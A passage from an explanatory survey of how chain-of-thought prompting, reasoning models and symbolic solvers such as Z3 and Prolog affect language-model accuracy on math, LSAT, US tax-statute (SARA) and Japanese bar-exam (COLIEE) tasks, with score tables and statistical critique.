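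They then had models write a formal plan, as a Python program for mathematics or as statements in formal logic for logic puzzles. They compared three ways of finishing the problem: the model answered immediately after the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a symbolic solver ran the plan. The solver was the Python interpreter for mathematics and the theorem prover Z3 for logic. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's scores on four datasets. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, while ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems.

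| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (easier deductive set) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan and then answering immediately scored only 3 points higher than answering directly. Working through the plan added another 52 points. Python got the right answer from 94.4% of the plans, so the model usually planned the right calculation but could not carry it out reliably without writing down the intermediate results. With larger numbers, or with the logic puzzles in ContextHub, it made many mistakes even when it wrote them down, and the solver did much better.

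This suggests that a chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out steps it has already identified. However, the result applies to models that can already plan. The equation-only test with LaMDA in 2022 suggested that written steps also helped that model set up the problem. A solver, in turn, is useful only if the model can express the problem in the solver's language. On FOLIO, about 17% of Llama's translations into formal logic would not run, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

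Most of the work in the legal examples so far would count as planning, including deciding whether Maria's telephone call amounts to giving an address in writing. If the plan wrongly records that it does, Z3 would derive that the landlord owes her double the deposit.

Even so, a chain can help with a rule that has several elements. One dataset consists of murder mysteries in which the killer is the suspect who had a motive, the means and an opportunity. A chain raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these from 70.8% to 87.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.4% to 85.2%. The elements are the same in every story, so the model never has to find the rule, but it must match clues to the elements for each suspect.

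In another part of the same collection, where the task is to assign people to teams, a chain of thought lowered the scores of ten of the fourteen models when the prompt had no solved examples. With one solved example, a chain raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 63.6% to 89.2%. Sprague and colleagues think the last step, turning the assessments of each person into an assignment, was hard to follow from the instructions and clearer in the example.

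### The law school admission test

The Law School Admission Test, or LSAT, helps American law schools choose their students. It requires no legal training and contains no legal rules to apply, so it separates the general reasoning that lawyers need from the law itself. Sprague and colleagues used three kinds of LSAT questions:

- Logical reasoning questions are about short arguments. They ask, for example, which assumption an argument needs.
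- Reading comprehension questions are about a longer passage.
- Analytical reasoning questions, often called logic games, give a set of conditions and ask which arrangement satisfies them.

The table gives the average over all 14 models, without solved examples, and the scores of the two strongest.

| Questions | Average, direct | Average, with steps | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with steps | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with steps |
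|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 65.9 | 65.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.5 | 73.2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| Analytical reasoning | 25.9 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 37.8 |

On average, a chain made almost no difference to logical reasoning or reading comprehension. GPT-4o gained 6.7 points on the reading questions, but the researchers' software could not extract an answer from 9.7% of its direct responses. Those responses presumably counted as wrong, which would explain much of the gain. Across the ten models that Sprague and colleagues tested with three solved examples in the prompt, average accuracy on reading comprehension was lower with chains (67.2%) than with direct answers (70.7%).

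The result for logic games is more surprising. These puzzles have explicit conditions, so a chain should help, yet the average rose by only 2 points and stayed close to the 20% expected from random guessing. In one published response, to a puzzle about scheduling student reports over three days, Llama 3.1 70B correctly copied the condition that neither Olivia nor Robert can report in the afternoon. It then wrote that option A "does not violate any conditions directly", although option A has Robert reporting on Monday afternoon. As in Maria's case, the model had both the rule and the fact but matched them incorrectly.

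### A perfect score, with thinking on and off

GPT-3.5 scored 149 on the LSAT and GPT-4 scored 163, out of a maximum of 180. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the April 2025 exam, which became public after all eight models' training data cutoffs. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, answered all 77 questions correctly. Ku also gave the models 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Both sets contain only logical reasoning and reading comprehension, so the study does not show whether the newer models can do logic games.

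Users can turn off the trained reasoning in two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Turning it on raised GPT-5's accuracy on the 1,037 questions from 95.5% to 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4's from 95.4% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension.

These gains look small partly because there was so little room for improvement. A model that already gets 95.5% right cannot gain more than 4.5 points. Converting Ku's percentages into numbers of wrong answers makes the effect easier to see:

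| Model and section | Questions | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 633 | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-5, reading comprehension | 404 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 633 | 38 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading comprehension | 404 | 10 | 9 |

Thinking removed about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and about half of Claude Opus 4's. The evidence is fairly weak for Ku's conclusion that extended thinking benefits logical inference more than text comprehension. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 made only ten mistakes in reading comprehension. Thinking corrected five of them but introduced four new ones. GPT-5 made more reading comprehension mistakes than Claude Opus 4 without thinking, and thinking removed most of them.

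Another problem with the older tests is that the models may have seen them in training. A model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to reason, so memorization would raise scores when thinking is off and make thinking look less useful than it is. The gains were larger on the new exam, at 5.2 points for GPT-5 and 7.8 for Claude Opus 4. But with 77 questions, that means four and six more correct answers, and only the second result is statistically significant. The models may also have written out some steps when thinking was off, since the basic prompt only asked for the answer and did not forbid an explanation. In that case, the comparison would understate the value of written reasoning as a whole.

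In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that telling models to write out steps barely improved the average model's logical reasoning. Ku found that trained reasoning removed most of the remaining errors of two much stronger models. These gains are hard to compare because either the training or the strength of the models could explain the difference.

Ku's results for two small models show that long chains alone are not enough for high accuracy. The models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and wrote chains in the same format, but they got only 57% and 63% of the 1,037 questions right, compared with 98% for R1. One question from the new exam involves an argument that treats playing cards as paper currency, which works only if the cards were made of paper. R1 found that assumption, but the 7-billion-parameter model chose an option about whether playing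 cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690 and explained at length why the argument needed it.

Majority voting did not fix such errors. On the new exam, voting over five answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's logical reasoning score from 52% to 50%, apparently because most of its chains made the same mistake. Ku had more success with a second model that scored each chain on whether it judged every answer option correctly and for the right reason, which a vote on the final letter cannot check. Choosing the highest-scoring of five chains raised the overall score from 51.9% to 63.6%. That is nine more correct answers out of 77 in a pilot with one small model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

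### What the instruction still adds

By 2024, developers had trained many ordinary models to write out steps without being asked. According to Sprague and colleagues, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did so by default on reasoning problems. The wording of the instruction also mattered less than in 2022, when Kojima and colleagues saw large differences between phrases. Sprague and colleagues tried four common step-by-step prompts with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets and got nearly the same average score with each.

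With reasoning models, the instruction makes even less difference. Ku gave each of the eight models three versions of the LSAT prompt. The first asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and should identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong option with reasons, and confirm its choice. The third told it to reply with only a single letter. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between the prompts.

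The models still reasoned before replying to the single-letter prompt, so they were not answering directly. That is probably why the detailed instructions added nothing. The detailed prompt may even have hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did slightly but significantly worse in logical reasoning with it than with the other two prompts. Ku ran many such comparisons, though, so this result could be chance.

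There are clearer cases of harm among the models of 2024. Sprague and colleagues had models plan a long answer before writing it, then had another model grade only the answer. The share of good answers fell from 69.9% to 46.2% for Qwen 2 7B but rose from 79.3% to 91.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average over all models hardly changed despite these large effects in both directions, so someone who wants to use such a prompt for legal memos would have to test it on the particular model.

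Trained reasoning can also hurt accuracy. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a string of letters reads the same backwards. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with its thinking mode off and 88.6% with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

There is some evidence of a similar problem with logic questions in ordinary language. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. GPT-4o checked each response for flaws, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step, and the study measured how often flawed responses still reached the right answer. On a set of mathematics problems, 40.8% of the reasoning models' flawed responses did so, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set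 of logic questions, the reasoning models had the lower rate, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

Nyandwi and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how well the models recover from mistakes, and suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's form is enough for LogiQA2. But their list of flaws includes the "lucky guess", which they define as a correct answer with wrong reasoning. Every lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery, and the ordinary models may have guessed right more often. The percentages also leave out responses without flaws, so they do not show which kind of model answered more LogiQA2 questions correctly overall.

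## A tax statute: matching facts to the right provision

Unlike the LSAT, tax law supplies a great deal of law to apply, and its answers are often dollar amounts that researchers can check exactly. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) turned part of the US tax code into a benchmark called SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment). Several groups have since used it to test ordinary models, reasoning models, and models that leave the logical deductions to a symbolic solver.

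### Nine sections and 376 cases

SARA's rules are nine sections of the code, covering tax rates, marital status, dependents, exemptions, deductions and the unemployment tax that employers pay. The researchers shortened them heavily, kept cross-references only among the nine, and edited out ambiguity so that applying the rules doesn't require deciding what an unclear term covers. The sections still have the structure of real legislation. About 50 provisions contain an exception or a substitution. For example, one replaces "$600" with "$750" in two earlier paragraphs if the person is neither married nor a surviving spouse.

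The 376 cases are invented. For each provision, the researchers wrote one short story in which it applies and one in which it doesn't. These 276 cases form an entailment task, in which the model gets the statute, the facts and a statement about them, and has to decide whether the statement is true. In the other 100 cases, the model has to work out how much tax somebody owes for a given year, and this can involve all nine sections.

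Holzenberger and colleagues also translated everything by hand into Prolog, a programming language made of rules and facts. In their notation, a marriage between Alice and Charlie on 8 August 2018 takes four lines:

```
marriage_(m).
agent_(m, alice).
agent_(m, charlie).
start_(m, "2018-08-08").
```

The first line declares an event, the next two name the people in it, and the last gives the date. Each provision becomes a rule that succeeds or fails depending on facts like these. The Prolog engine answers a question by searching for a proof from the rules and facts. The hand-written program got every case right, so each case has a definite answer under the edited law. But experts had to write the program, and a small mistake in one line can make the result wrong.

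In 2020, BERT, a small language model from 2018, did no better than chance on the entailment cases, and withholding the statute barely changed its score. In *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) then split the job into four tasks: finding the placeholders in a provision, such as "a taxpayer", working out which of them refer to the same person, working out how the provision depends on others, and filling the placeholders with people and amounts from the case. The dependencies can be confusing because the "taxpayer" in section 152(b)(1), for instance, is the person whom section 152(a) calls the "dependent". With this structure supplied by hand, a BERT-based model reached 59% on the 100 test cases.

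### GPT-3 and "Let's think step by step"

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested the most capable GPT-3 model of the time on the same 100 entailment cases, with and without the statute, and with and without Kojima and colleagues' phrase. Half of the statements are true, so guessing scores 50%.

| Examples in the prompt | Statute, direct | Statute, with steps | No statute, direct | No statute, with steps |
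|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 65 | 38 | 49 |
| Four, with answers only | 48 | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| Ten, with hand-written chains | – | 57 | – | 57 |

With the statute supplied, the phrase lowered accuracy from 71% to 65% when the prompt had no examples and raised it from 48% to 60% when it had four. Each score has a 90% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. The interval for a difference between two scores is wider, about 11 points either way if the runs are treated as independent. The 6-point fall could easily be chance, and the 12-point rise is barely significant at the 90% level and would not be at the more usual 95%. Because all the runs used the same cases, counting the cases on which the answer changed would be a more sensitive test, but the article gives only totals. These data do not establish whether the phrase helps or hurts.

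Other differences in the table are too large to dismiss. Adding the statute raised direct answering from 38% to 71%, and adding four examples with answers but no working lowered it to 48%.

The prompt with ten hand-written chains scored 14 points below the best prompt, but the chains may not account for the whole gap, because the two prompts also contained different statutory text. The best prompt contained only the most relevant section of the statute, while the ten-example prompt contained a fixed selection from five sections, chosen to suit the test set as a whole. The longer text may explain part of the gap. Accuracy stayed at 57% when that text was removed, so the model apparently made little use of it.

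The steps also did not help on the cases that involve numbers, where the earlier experiments suggest they would. On those 72 cases, adding the phrase to a prompt without examples lowered the score from 53 correct to 44. On the 28 cases without numbers, it raised the score from 18 to 21.

### The stepmother

Section 152(d)(2) lists the relationships that can make someone a taxpayer's "qualifying relative". Paragraph (A) covers children and their descendants, (B) brothers, sisters, stepbrothers and stepsisters, (C) the father or mother "or an ancestor of either", and (D) a stepfather or stepmother.

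In one SARA case, Charlie is Bob's father, Dorothy is Bob's mother, and Alice married Charlie in 2018. The statement to judge is that Alice bears a relationship to Bob under section 152(d)(2)(C). The prompt contained the statute and the ten worked examples. GPT-3 correctly wrote that Alice is Charlie's wife, that Charlie is Bob's father, and that Alice is therefore Bob's stepmother. It then wrongly concluded that the statement was true, because stepmothers come under section 152(d)(2)(D), not (C).

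The model inferred a fact not stated in the case and then matched it to the wrong provision. Maria's deposit claim went wrong in the same way. More steps about the family would not have helped, because the chain lacks a step that sets out what paragraph (C) requires and compares "stepmother" with "father or mother".

Blair-Stanek and colleagues attribute the error to the model confusing (C) with (D). That is plausible, but (D) never appears in the chain. The model might have counted a stepmother as a kind of mother, or it might have been biased toward answering yes.

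GPT-3 might also have recalled the law incorrectly. It had evidently been trained on the real tax code, because given the text of SARA's nine sections, it produced the right section number for eight. But its recall was unreliable. When a prompt left out the statute, GPT-3 wrote that section 152(d)(2)(A) covers a "brother or sister by whole or half blood", when that paragraph covers children.

### Statutes about portles

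To rule out memory, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes from nonsense words. One of them, section 1001, works like this:

- (a) A rolang is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- (b) A soultratessly is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- (c) A parkinse is any portle or any frestes.

GPT-3 was told that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. The correct answer is no, because portles appear only in (c). When told to think step by step, GPT-3 went through all three definitions and correctly placed portles under parkinse, but then wrote that section 1001(b) applies because Alexis is a portle.

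GPT-3 got 78% of such questions right, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy fell to 69% when each term had four alternatives instead of two. The model got 6,537 of 9,000 questions right with the definitions in statute form and 6,562 with the same definitions as plain numbered sentences, so legal formatting was not the cause of its errors. In 2,204 of its 2,272 wrong or unclear answers on the nonsense-word questions, the model said that a provision applied when it didn't. The same tendency would produce the stepmother error.

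Adding two worked examples raised accuracy from 78% to 100% on the simplest statutes, and from 75% to 81% on statutes with three alternatives and three levels of definition. Each example quotes the subsection the question asks about, then checks whether the person's label is on its list, which is the step missing from the stepmother chain. The experiment did not test direct answering, so it does not show what GPT-3 would have scored without any steps.

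Even with the examples, GPT-3 could apply the wrong provision. One question was whether section 1001(c)(2) applied to Nicholas, a pushotyptopses. GPT-3 answered yes, stating that (c)(2) covers any ersubs or pushotyptopses. It correctly matched Nicholas to that text, but the text came from (b)(2).

### GPT-4 misreads a "not"

When OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023, it used a tax calculation copied word for word from case 9 of SARA. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) ran the model on all 376 cases with the same instructions to spell out its reasoning "in painstaking detail". It judged 67% of the true-or-false statements correctly. Of the 100 tax amounts, it declined to answer two, came within 10% on 76, and came within a dollar on only 31.

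One of GPT-4's errors concerns section 151(b), which gives a taxpayer an exemption for a spouse if the couple does *not* file a joint return and the spouse has no income. Alice and Bob are married, Bob has no income, and they file jointly. GPT-4 answered that Alice gets the exemption "since they are married, file their taxes jointly, and Bob has no gross income". It matched the joint return to the right element of the statute but treated that element as satisfied, when filing jointly means it is not.

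The researchers read GPT-4's reasoning in the 22 cases where its answer was off by at least 10%. Every error came from misreading the statute, not from arithmetic. In ten cases, GPT-4 disallowed the personal exemption for years in which the statute still allowed it. This fits Sprague and colleagues' distinction between planning and execution, because the model calculated correctly from the wrong rule. However, arithmetic mistakes are often small, and the researchers did not review the 45 answers that were off by more than a dollar but less than 10%, so the finding applies only to large errors.

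### Tax amounts, with and without Prolog

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, tested newer models on the 100 tax amounts and counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

1. The model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself.
2. The model translates both the statutes and the case into a Prolog program, and the Prolog engine runs it.
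3. The Prolog engine already has the experts' version of the statutes, and the model translates only the case. The prompt includes five similar cases with expert translations.

With Prolog, the system can abstain if the program doesn't run, produces something other than an amount, or takes more than ten seconds. The taxpayer would then have to go to a professional. The table shows correct and wrong answers. Where they add up to less than 100, the rest are abstentions.

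| Model | Type | No solver | Model writes all the Prolog | Experts' statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 22 / 78 | 11 / 43 | 78 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 | 40 / 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 | 87 / 8 |
| o3 | reasoning | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 | 81 / 13 |
| GPT-5 | mixed system | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 | 86 / 9 |

Jurayj and colleagues call the first method "direct", meaning that it uses no solver. The models could still write out their working before giving an amount, so the first column compares kinds of model and does not measure the effect of written steps. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same base model. R1 got 74 amounts right and V3 got 22. The link between GPT-4.1 and o3 is a guess based on their identical prices and close release dates.

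When the models wrote all the Prolog themselves, every model in the table gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because many of the programs failed to run and so gave no answer. Only o3 also got more cases right.

With the experts' statutes, GPT-4.1 went from 48 correct answers to 87. The program now has a sound rule for every provision, so a query about section 152(d)(2)(C) runs only the rule for (C). That rule would fail for Alice unless the model had wrongly recorded her as Bob's mother. The choice of examples also mattered, as GPT-4.1 got 71 right when the researchers picked the five solved cases at random.

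This method also reversed the ranking of ordinary and reasoning models. V3 beat R1 by 78 to 40, and an ordinary Llama model beat its reasoning version by 70 to 29. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long chains help with calculating tax or deciding which parts of the statute matter, but interfere with the simpler job of copying the pattern of expert translations. Training may have taught the reasoning models to work through deductions meant for Prolog. A long chain also pushes the facts of the case into the middle of a very long text, between the Prolog statutes and the final translation, where models often overlook material.

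The researchers tested neither explanation, and the pattern doesn't hold consistently across models. GPT-4.1 beat o3 by only six cases, and the reasoning version of a smaller Qwen model got more cases right than the ordinary one, 47 to 42. R1's low score came mainly from abstentions. With the experts' statutes, it abstained 44 times and V3 four times. Among the programs that gave an answer, R1's were right 71% of the time and V3's 81%. So R1 probably struggled more with writing Prolog that fitted the experts' program than with understanding the facts.

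Every method failed on two cases. In both, somebody hires overlapping groups of people for different parts of the year. Each case was available as a solved example when the methods were tested on the other, but one example of this unusual structure was apparently not enough.

### What a wrong answer costs

Exact-match scores treat a $10 error and a $100,000 error alike. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated the average cost of letting each system file the returns. Write *y* for the correct tax and *ŷ* for the system's answer. A case costs:

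- *ŷ* − *y* if the answer is too high, because the taxpayer overpays;
- 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*) if the answer is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of *y*, whichever is larger, because US law imposes a 20% penalty on a substantial understatement;
- $270 if the system abstains, the average cost for an American to file a return;
- nothing otherwise.

If the correct tax is $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $10,000 costs $2,000, and an answer of $16,000 costs nothing. The formula is lenient towards low answers because it assigns no cost to moderate understatements.

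| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| GPT-5, no solver | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| o3, no solver | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writing all the Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-4.1, experts' statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1, experts' statutes, two answers must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
| GPT-5, experts' statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
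| GPT-5, experts' statutes, two answers must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

GPT-5 without a solver got three quarters of the cases right but still cost more on average than sending everyone to a professional. A few very large overstatements can dominate the average, which also makes it uncertain. GPT-4.1's average cost of $248, for example, has a 90% margin of error of ±$342.

In the rows where two answers must agree, the researchers sampled two translations and abstained if the results differed, a stricter rule than majority voting. This removed six of GPT-4.1's correct answers and three wrong ones, at least one of which must have been very expensive. It raised the cost for GPT-5, because the wrong answers it removed had cost almost nothing and each extra abstention cost $270.

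### Newer scores and changed numbers

By 2026, the best models were close to the maximum score on the entailment task. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) compared models working alone with models that translate the case for use with the experts' Prolog version of the statutes. The table gives scores as percentages, and a tax amount counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

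| Model | True or false, alone | True or false, with solver | Tax amount, alone | Tax amount, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 72.9 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 87.5 |

The solver made a very large difference to GPT-4o's tax amounts but very little to GPT-5.1's. It lowered every score on true-or-false questions. Many of these questions need hardly any deduction, so the solver can help little, but a translation that departs slightly from the experts' notation can still make the answer wrong.

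SARA has been online since 2020, and newer models may have learned its answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a quiz in which a model had to pick out the exact wording of a SARA case from versions with a few synonyms swapped in. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, and GPT-4.1 between 31% and 37%. The researchers then changed the numbers in the cases, in the statute, or in both. These are the results for true-or-false questions that involve numbers:

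| Model | Original | New case numbers | New statute numbers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, alone | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, alone | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, alone | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2, with solver | 96 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with solver | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

Rewording cases without changing their numbers had little effect, so the newer models do not depend on SARA's exact phrasing. Scores dropped when the numbers changed, which suggests that memorization had inflated the original scores, though the new questions may also be harder. When the numbers in the cases were changed, the false statements were off by only 1% to 5%, too little for an approximate calculation to detect. Memorization also seems a weaker explanation for the results on tax amounts, where GPT-5's score fell only from 80% to 74% when both sets of numbers changed.

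In these tests, too, the prompt asked models working "alone" for a brief explanation before the answer, so they were not answering directly. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, came closer to testing direct answers. They required models to return a single number and left each model's reasoning settings at the default, which meant that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without a chain of thought. GPT-5.2 came within 10% of the correct tax in only 30% of cases, and within 1% in 7%. In Kordjamshidi and colleagues' test, with reasoning on and room for an explanation, it had matched 73% of amounts exactly. The two studies differ in their prompts and slightly in their cases, but the large gap suggests that written steps still matter a great deal for calculating tax.

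### Solving a case and checking it

The four models that reasoned by default (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) came within 10% of the correct amount on 89% to 97% of Sadowski and Chudziak's 91 cases. The researchers then removed a necessary amount from some cases and inserted a contradictory statement into others. They told the models to return no amount if the facts did not determine one.

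In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they file separately, so she owes $6,621. When the researchers deleted her income, GPT-5 mini abstained. When they instead added a sentence saying that Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017, it still returned $6,621, the tax she owes if they file separately.

This was typical. On 108 contradictory cases, the four models abstained at most 15% of the time and gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time. Yet when Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini correctly identified the conflict between filing jointly and filing separately.

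Sadowski and Chudziak suggest, as a possible explanation, that a missing income leaves a step of the calculation without an input, while a contradiction leaves two values and the model can continue with either. They recorded only the final answers, so it is unknown whether the conflict appeared in the chains of thought before the model chose one value.

As a simple remedy, they also tried running the check as a separate call and abstaining whenever it reported a contradiction. Abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 71% and 83% across all six models, and accuracy on undamaged cases fell by at most 5 points. Solving the case three times and looking for disagreement caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, although most of the models ran with settings that leave little variation between attempts.

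With the four reasoning models, the check caught at least 95% of conflicts about filing status but only 30% to 59% of conflicts about dependents. Some of those apparent misses may be correct, because a child counts as a dependent only if the statute's tests on matters such as age and support are met. A case can therefore say that Alice has a child and no dependents without contradicting itself. The check was also useless for finding missing facts, because it reported that something was missing in 80% of the undamaged cases. It often cited details that SARA's short stories leave out, such as whether the taxpayer is blind.

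Contradictions can lie in the statute as well as in the facts. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o on an inconsistency in the tax code. Chain-of-thought prompting made the model's answers more accurate when the researchers pointed it to the problem, but it struggled to find the inconsistency without an expert's guidance.

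## Japanese bar exam statements: prompts that imitate a lawyer's method

The prompts in the tax experiments asked for reasoning but did not tell the model how a lawyer would organize it. *Legal Prompting* (Yu, Quartey and Schilder, 2022) tested prompts that name a legal method, such as IRAC, on statements from the Japanese bar exam and reported that they worked better than general step-by-step prompts. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, and later studies disagree about whether such prompts help.

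### The COLIEE task

The statements come from COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment, which has run since 2014. In its entailment task, the organizers supply a statement and the relevant articles of the Japanese Civil Code, and a system must decide whether the statement is true. About half the statements are true, so guessing scores about 50%.

One statement concerns "assistance", a form of guardianship for adults. According to the statement, the family court may end assistance without a request once the grounds for it no longer exist. Under Article 18, the court must end it at the request of the person concerned, a spouse, a public prosecutor or somebody else on a list. The statement is false because it leaves out the need for a request, though almost all of its other wording matches the article.

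The organizers supply the articles, so the model doesn't have to remember Japanese law. This makes the task a fairly good test of whether a prompt helps with applying a rule. The main drawback is that the yearly test is small. It had 81 statements in 2021, 109 in 2022, and 74 in 2025, the last figure according to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), a report by one of the competing teams.

### Nine legal templates

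Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-3.5. They took nine templates from a survey of schemes that law schools teach. Each template was a single line in the prompt, such as "Approach: Issue, rule, application, conclusion", with no explanation of the steps and no solved example. The templates included TREACC (topic, rule, explanation, analysis, counterarguments, conclusion) and TRIAccC (topic, rule, issues, analysis including cases, conclusion).

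The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Prompt or system | 2021 (of 81) | 2022 (of 109) | Total (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 57 | 74 | 131 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 59 | 82 | 141 |
| IRAC | 61 | 77 | 138 |
| TREACC | 65 | 78 | 143 |
| TRIAccC | 63 | 81 | 144 |
| Eight examples from an exam website | 62 | 83 | 145 |
| Eight examples from the training data | 62 | 86 | 148 |

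All nine legal templates beat the general instruction "Let's think step by step" in 2021, but all nine did worse than it in 2022. Over both years, the best template got three more answers right than the general instruction, and IRAC got three fewer. Few-shot prompts did slightly better than either the legal templates or the general instruction.

Any of these differences could be noise. TREACC's lead of six answers in 2021 would be significant on a standard paired test only if the template corrected six wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. TREACC was also the best of nine templates, and the top score among nine is usually partly luck. Small changes in wording had effects of a similar size. With an older version of GPT-3, adding the word "following" to the direct-answer prompt raised the score from 58 to 60.

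Yu and colleagues tested for significance by comparing their best prompts with the competition winners. Most of the winners used much smaller models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the prompts. The reported p-values are 0.052 for 2021 (65 correct answers against 57) and 0.014 for 2022 (86 against 74). Both match a calculation that treats the winner's score as exact. Allowing for chance in both scores gives about 0.15 and 0.07, neither of which is significant at the usual 5% level.

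The stronger claim in 2022 was based on results from the older GPT-3. On the 2021 test, that model got 60 statements right when it answered directly, 51 with the general instruction "Let's think step by step" and 66 with the best legal template. The template beat the general instruction by 15 statements, mainly because the general instruction scored 9 below the direct prompt. With GPT-3.5, the direct prompt scored 58 and the general instruction 59.

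Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by training it further on past COLIEE questions. The model answered 62 questions correctly on the 2021 test after training on the answers alone, 58 when each answer in the training data was followed by the most relevant sentence of the article, and 54 after training on explanations that GPT-3.5 had written itself. The researchers suspect that some of those explanations were wrong.

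### Output format

The researchers also obtained answers differently for the two kinds of prompt. With the general instruction, "Let's think step by step", they called the model twice, first for the reasoning and then for the answer. With a legal template, they called it once and ended the prompt with "True or False?", so the model could answer before it reasoned.

In the published IRAC example, GPT-3.5's answer contradicts its own reasoning. A has a money claim against B, but also owes B compensation for injuring B. The statement is that A may not cancel one debt against the other (a set-off). Article 509 forbids a set-off by someone who owes compensation for an injury, unless the injured person acquired the claim from somebody else. GPT-3.5 began its answer with "False", then explained that A's debt is compensation for an injury and concluded that A may not assert a set-off, which is what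 the statement claims.

The reasoning is sound enough, but it supports the opposite of the model's answer. It also lacks IRAC's separate parts, and the model quotes the exception without checking whether it applies. In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, reasoning that came after the answer did not help, and it could not have helped here either. If many of the IRAC answers looked like this one, the scores don't show how well a model does when it works through IRAC before answering.

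The names of the steps may not matter much. IRACDD adds "defence" and "damages" to IRAC, though neither is relevant to whether an article entails a statement. It scored 61 and 75, compared with 61 and 77 for plain IRAC.

### Stating the law first

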